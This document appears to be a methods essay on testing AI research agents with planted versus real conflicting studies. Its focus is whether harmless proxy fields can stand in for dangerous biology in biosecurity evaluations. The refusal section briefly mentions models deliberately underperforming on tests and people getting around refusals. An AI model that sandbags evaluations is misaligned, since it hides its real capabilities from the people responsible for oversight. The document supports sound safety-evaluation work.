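None of these studies tests the same research agents on closely matched planted and real scientific conflicts. An evaluator could start with recent Cochrane reviews in which the trials disagree and the reviewers explain which ones deserve more weight. For each review, the evaluator would prepare three corpora:

- The real trials, with the review itself removed.
- The same trials with the treatment renamed, as Mo and colleagues did.
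- A planted version about an invented treatment, with the same number of trials, the same sample sizes and document lengths, and the same kinds of flaw.

Comparing the real and renamed trials would show how much the agents rely on prior knowledge, and comparing the renamed and planted trials would show how their judgments change when the evaluator invents the evidence. The same language model should rewrite the documents in all three corpora so that agents can't recognize the planted ones by their style. Each agent's score should count both the unsound trials it accepts and the sound ones it rejects.

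To compare rankings, the evaluator would calculate a rank correlation across agents. If $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks and no agents are tied, then for $n$ agents

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

An approximate confidence interval comes from converting $\rho$ to $\operatorname{artanh}(\rho)$, which has a standard error of about $1.03/\sqrt{n-3}$, and converting the limits back. For an observed correlation of 0.7, the intervals are:

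| Agents tested | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.82 to 0.99 |
| 8 | −0.04 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.36 to 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |

Teo and colleagues compared four agents, which gives almost no information about how well performance on planted conflicts predicts judgment on real literature. If the true correlation between the two is 0.8, an evaluator needs about 31 agents for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 0.5.

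The agents tested should be as independent as possible, because thirty agents built on three companies' models may behave so similarly that they provide far fewer than thirty independent data points. Adding a few very weak agents will usually raise the correlation, because they do badly on everything. But users are more likely to be choosing among strong agents, so the evaluator should report the correlation for those separately.

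Testing on too few questions makes transfer look worse than it is. *EnterpriseRAG* has 282 planted conflicts and 27 real ones. If the agents' true success rates averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, random error with that many questions could reduce a true correlation of 0.9 to about 0.65. With 200 questions of each kind, the correlation would fall only to about 0.81. The drop would be somewhat smaller in practice because all the agents answer the same questions.

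Comparing error rates takes more questions than comparing ranks. For an agent that fails 30% of the time, estimating the gap between its error rates on planted and real material to within five percentage points would require about 650 independent questions of each kind. Matching planted questions to similar real ones could reduce that number. The evaluator should decide before the test how small the gap must be for the two rates to count as similar.

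The evaluator can compare the causes of failure by classifying the failures in the logs and then trying a remedy on both planted and real material. In *DRNOISE*, for example, telling GPT-5.4 to prefer underlying records to summaries removed most of its errors. If a similar instruction greatly reduces errors on planted trials but barely changes those on real ones, the two tests measure different weaknesses, even if they rank the agents identically.

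Computing costs shouldn't prevent such a study. Jung and colleagues spent about $3,337 on their main experiment, including the scoring. Expert time is harder to find, since their doctors needed an average of six minutes to judge each fact, and a long answer can contain more than 50 facts.

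## Can harmless topics stand in for dangerous ones in biosecurity tests?

Biosecurity evaluators want to know how well an AI agent judges published methods in dangerous areas of biology, but a corpus about those methods would itself be dangerous. They could instead test the agent on a harmless subject that demands similar skills, such as drying yeast. This helps only if scores on the harmless subject predict ability in the dangerous one, and no published study appears to have checked this for tests that use planted studies.

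### Why it matters which methods work

Suppose an orchid grower finds ten published methods for germinating the seeds of a rare species, but only two work. If $K$ of $N$ methods work, trying them in random order takes an average of $(N+1)/(K+1)$ attempts to find one that works, or about 3.7 here. An agent that could pick out a working method from the papers would cut this to one attempt. If each attempt takes three months, the grower would save an average of eight months.

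Someone planning to cause harm would save time in the same way. Trial and error is even slower when a method depends on unwritten skill, because a person whose attempt fails can't tell whether the method was bad or they carried it out badly.

In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls for tests of whether agents can use published papers and other open information to replicate the capabilities of closed-source biological tools. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, includes literature review and combining information from several sources among the tasks evaluators could measure. It classes both as skills with many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse.

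### The answer key as a hazard

To build a corpus on dangerous methods, an evaluator would have to gather the relevant papers, find out which methods work and write that down. This answer key would be more useful to a malicious reader than the papers, because it would remove the uncertainty that makes them hard to use.

Planting false methods wouldn't make the corpus safe, since anyone with the answer key could discard them. The planted errors could even add to the danger, because an error is worth planting only if it makes a method fail. A list of good errors would therefore show which steps matter most. Deleting the key after the test wouldn't be enough either, because a successful agent's reports would contain most of the same information.

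Some methods may have no published results showing whether they work. The evaluator would then need to run laboratory experiments to complete the answer key, and those might be unsafe or illegal.

NIST advises evaluators to consider the harm that pieces of information could cause in combination as well as individually. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends sharing private datasets only with developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them for a decision. It also recommends restricting detailed interpretations of proxy results to trusted networks. Under that rule, an evaluator could publish a yeast corpus and every agent's score on it, but not a detailed account of what the scores imply about a dangerous field.

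### Matching the proxy to the target

At least four features of a field affect how hard its literature is to judge. In a harmless field, the evaluator can measure all of them:

- To find out how scattered the evidence is, count the documents an agent must combine to answer a typical question.
- To find out how often methods fail to reproduce, have a laboratory try a sample of them.
- To find out how much depends on unwritten skill, give competent newcomers the written method and compare their success with that of experienced workers.
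- To find out how well models already know the field, ask them the questions without the corpus.

Taking the same measurements in the dangerous field would recreate the hazard. The evaluator could instead ask a few specialists to rate each feature as low, medium or high without recording any methods. These ratings would be crude and should probably stay private too, but they would reveal far less than an answer key.

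Yeast storage, cheese cultures and orchid propagation differ a lot on these features. The entries below are rough judgments rather than measurements.

| Feature | Yeast storage | Cheese cultures | Orchid propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How scattered the evidence is | Low to medium: mostly in journals | High: journals, patents, trade manuals and company know-how | High: journals, society bulletins and growers' notes, often about one species |
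| How often methods fail to reproduce | Medium: results vary with strain, drying and rewetting | Medium to high: milk and cultures vary | High: a method for one species may fail with another |
| How much depends on unwritten skill | Low to medium | High | High |
| How well models know the field | Well | Well for common cheeses, less well for commercial cultures | Well for popular houseplants, poorly for rare species |
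| Time needed to check a method | Days to weeks | Days for a culture's activity, months for a mature cheese | Months to years |

Yeast is the most convenient of the three because a laboratory can check a disputed method quickly by counting live cells. But it would be a poor match for a dangerous field where evidence is scattered and much of the skill is unwritten. Orchids would be closer to such a field, though many orchid studies conflict only because they concern different species, so the answer key would have to allow for both studies being right. Cheese falls somewhere in between. An evaluator who chose it should measure something like how fast a culture acidifies milk, because experts can disagree about taste.

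No harmless field is likely to match the dangerous one on every feature, so it makes sense to test the agent in one that is easier and one that is harder. For tests of safeguards, NIST recommends that a proxy task be at least as easy as the harmful outcome it represents. An agent that fails an easier task would probably fail the dangerous one too, while success on a harder task should cause concern. If an agent scores 90% on yeast and 40% on orchids, and the dangerous field lies between them in difficulty, the evaluator has learned little about the agent's ability in that field.

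### A formula for similarity

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a more formal way to choose proxies. They describe each task with 18 numbers that cover the thinking, knowledge and resources it requires and the kind of risk it poses. If $p_k$ and $t_k$ are the numbers for the proxy and the target, and $w_k$ is the weight given to feature $k$, the similarity of the two tasks is

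$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,p_k\,t_k}{\left|\sum_k w_k\,p_k\right|\,\left|\sum_k w_k\,t_k\right|}$$

A second formula converts similarity into the probability that the proxy is valid:

$$P(\text{valid}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 S)}}$$

A harmless task counts as a valid proxy for a dangerous one if AI's effect on people's performance at the harmless task correlates at 0.25 or higher with its effect at the dangerous task. In a worked example, a harmless biology task has a similarity of 0.78 to a dangerous one, which gives it an 88% chance of being a valid proxy.

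Vaccaro and colleagues made up the numbers in this example to illustrate the method, and they shouldn't reassure anyone. With the same values ($\beta_0 = 0.75$ and $\beta_1 = 1.59$), a proxy with no similarity to the target would still have a 68% chance of being valid. A correlation of 0.25 is also a low standard, because one score then explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. The similarity formula needs work too, since doubling all the weights halves $S$ even though neither task has changed.

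A bigger difficulty is that estimating $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ requires measurements on target tasks, which a proxy is supposed to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking whether a proxy predicts performance on similar but distinct tasks. An evaluator could test the same agents on planted papers about yeast, cheese and orchids. If the agents that judge yeast papers best aren't also the best at judging orchid papers, there is little reason to expect their ranking to hold in a dangerous field. Even if the ranking holds across all three, the dangerous field could differ in ways that no harmless field does.

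### When the proxy score is too high or too low

Models may know less about the dangerous field because developers have removed text about it from their training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filtering out text related to biological threats to make openly released models safer. A model trained this way could use its background knowledge to catch a bad yeast paper but would have less knowledge to use in the dangerous field, so its yeast score would overstate how well it catches bad papers there. The gap may be small, since skills can carry over from one area of biology to another despite such filtering, as NIST warns. An agent that can search can also read some of the material that was filtered out.

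A proxy score can also understate an agent's ability. A rare orchid may be more obscure than the dangerous subject it represents, or the evaluator may not have drawn out the agent's full ability. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out in *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) that changing a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can affect its score, and that evaluators don't always report the setting. NTI adds that a low score helps rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to that ability and the evaluator got the system's best performance.

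Refusals complicate direct comparisons between the two fields. If a model refuses a share $r$ of questions and answers the rest with accuracy $a$, its score is

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,a$$

A model that is 80% accurate but refuses 60% of the questions scores only 32%. Someone who gets around the refusals could still use the model's full ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) therefore describes testing "low-refusal" versions of models, and advises checking whether a low score comes from refusal or deliberate underperformance.

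Some safeguards switch to a different model instead of making the original one refuse. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms: Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk biology. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5, because Anthropic's system either refused them or sent them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, the switch was recorded in a separate log, so an evaluator who read only the answers could have missed it. Suppose Fable 5 would get 80% of a test right and Opus 4.8 would get 50%. If Opus 4.8 answered 70% of the questions and Fable 5 answered the rest, the combined score would be 59%, which isn't an accurate score for either model.

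Harmless proxies can also trigger safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that benign requests would sometimes trigger the model's safeguards. The problem seems to be small for most models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that almost every model answered almost every benign biology question, and that even the lowest-scoring model answered 75%. But a research agent takes many steps, and any of them could trigger a safeguard. If each step has a 1% chance of doing so, about 18% of 20-step runs will trigger at least one.

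An agent might also search less, or become more cautious, because a subject sounds dangerous. An evaluator can test for this without any dangerous information by giving the agent two versions of the yeast corpus. Both use an invented name for the yeast and have identical experiments and answer keys, but one describes it as a harmless baking organism and the other as a serious threat. A consistent difference in the agent's searches, refusals or accuracy would help show how much caution might contribute to a low score in a real dangerous field.

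*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) similarly combines 61 tasks based on legitimate research with 46 fictional high-risk scenarios, written by 14 experts to test both performance and refusal. In one version, the agent must accept or refuse each task and give its reasons. It gets credit for refusing a high-risk task only if at least one of its reasons matches a human reviewer's.

Refusal and ability need separate scores because one may be a poor guide to the other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a test in which models' refusals poorly predicted how risky their protein designs were. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses one benchmark for hazardous biological knowledge and another for refusals.

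### Choosing a method and making it work

After an agent identifies the right method, someone still has to carry it out. Suppose a newcomer to orchid growing succeeds with a good method 10% of the time. If the agent picks a good method 50% of the time, the newcomer has a 5% chance of success on the first attempt. An agent that picks a good method 90% of the time raises this to 9%. If the newcomer were also trained to succeed with a good method half the time, the chance would rise to 45%.

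*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) similarly notes that people with little skill may have good information but no laboratory or materials.

An agent's skill with text may still be useful in the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models first wrote accurate experimental protocols in late 2024, and that these protocols have since proved feasible in a laboratory. It also says models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping with failed experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for one sensitive procedure as those with only the internet.

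These findings concern writing protocols and fixing problems. An agent might do both well and still choose the wrong paper when two conflict, or choose the right paper and give poor advice when the experiment fails. A planted-literature score should therefore count as evidence only about how well an agent chooses which papers to trust, and should be combined with separate tests of troubleshooting and laboratory work.

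### What the official guidance says about proxies

NIST's draft describes five ways in which a test task can relate to the harmful task that concerns the evaluator:

| Relationship | What the evaluator tests |
|---|---|
| Close match | Essentially the same task |
| Safe proxy | A less risky version that needs the same capabilities |
| Subtask | One step of the harmful task |
| Similar capabilities | A different task that experts think needs similar skills |
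| Simpler task | Something much easier than the harmful task |

A yeast corpus fits best in the "similar capabilities" row. It would count as a safe proxy only if the evaluator could show that judging yeast papers takes the same skills as judging dangerous ones. NIST says that evidence from a distantly related task is usable only when a large error would be acceptable. It recommends that scientific and national security experts assess the relationship between the tasks, and that evaluators write down their assumptions and use several comparable tasks. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* notes that the draft was open for public comment until March 2025.

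The closest thing to a planted test in NIST's draft is a study in which people, some with AI assistance, must find and fix intentional errors in a protocol. The study tests whether someone can repair a single document, while a planted-literature test requires an agent to choose among many documents.

The AI Security Institute has published a method for testing models on longer scientific tasks. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink point out that most evaluations consist of short questions, but a useful scientific assistant has to help plan and carry out whole experiments.

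Developers already use ordinary biology tests in their risk assessments. *Frontier Capability Assessments* names LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and WMDP, which has multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge. Such benchmarks can contain shortcuts. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. A reader's list of scores in an online discussion of Anthropic's *System Card* puts Mythos 5 at 79.8% on patent questions from LABBench2. These questions test how well an agent handles technical documents, but a high score doesn't show that the agent can recognise a false one.

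None of this guidance describes a planted-literature test for biosecurity. The Frontier Model Forum lists 18 public biosafety evaluations from 2023 and 2024, sorted into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies, and none is a planted-literature test. One could still appear in a developer's system card or exist unpublished. The AI Security Institute says it can't reveal the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive.

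More guidance on proxies may be coming. NTI's working group, which includes evaluators from China, the European Union, the UK and the US, plans to examine whether proxy tasks measure the intended abilities. Its members are allowed to discuss only public information, so they can't settle the question by comparing private test results.

### Proxies or restricted direct tests?

Harmless proxies are safer, and they can also improve the science. Outside researchers can inspect a yeast corpus, correct its answer key, rerun the test on new models and repeat a disputed experiment. Restricted tests rarely allow this. Of the nine public evaluations of AI on harmful tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues list, only one released its data, and four didn't report how many people took part. Models should also be less likely to refuse or deliberately underperform when the subject is harmless.

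The case for testing dangerous topics directly is that they may differ from harmless ones. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that findings from benign tasks don't readily generalise to malicious ones, where the methods may be obscure and the worst case matters more than the average. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI judges a test of unwritten skill in a dangerous field to be much more informative about risk than LAB-Bench, which draws on published information about general biology. This is an expert judgment rather than a measurement, and the two tests differ in difficulty as well as subject. But only a direct test can show whether a model's safeguards work on dangerous topics.

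Organisations that already run restricted tests could check a proxy without creating another dangerous answer key. They could give the same models a yeast or orchid test and publish only the correlation between the two sets of scores. But a high correlation could arise just because stronger models do better on everything. To allow for this, the evaluator can also measure general ability and calculate a partial correlation. If $r_{pt}$ is the correlation between proxy and target scores, and $r_{pg}$ and $r_{tg}$ are their correlations with general ability, then

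$$r_{pt\cdot g} = \frac{r_{pt}-r_{pg}\,r_{tg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{pg}^2)(1-r_{tg}^2)}}$$

If the proxy and target scores correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.85 with general ability, their partial correlation controlling for general ability is only 0.28. The orchid test would still rank models reasonably well, but a cheaper test of general ability would rank them slightly better. The orchid test would also be a poor guide to a model with unusual strengths or gaps, such as one whose developer had filtered its training data.

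If the proxy adds little, the case for a small direct test is stronger. A government laboratory or a similarly secure institution could limit the test to a few questions whose answers its specialists already know, run the agent without internet access, and release only the scores. The specialists should also delete the agent's reports after marking them, since a good report would contain the answers.
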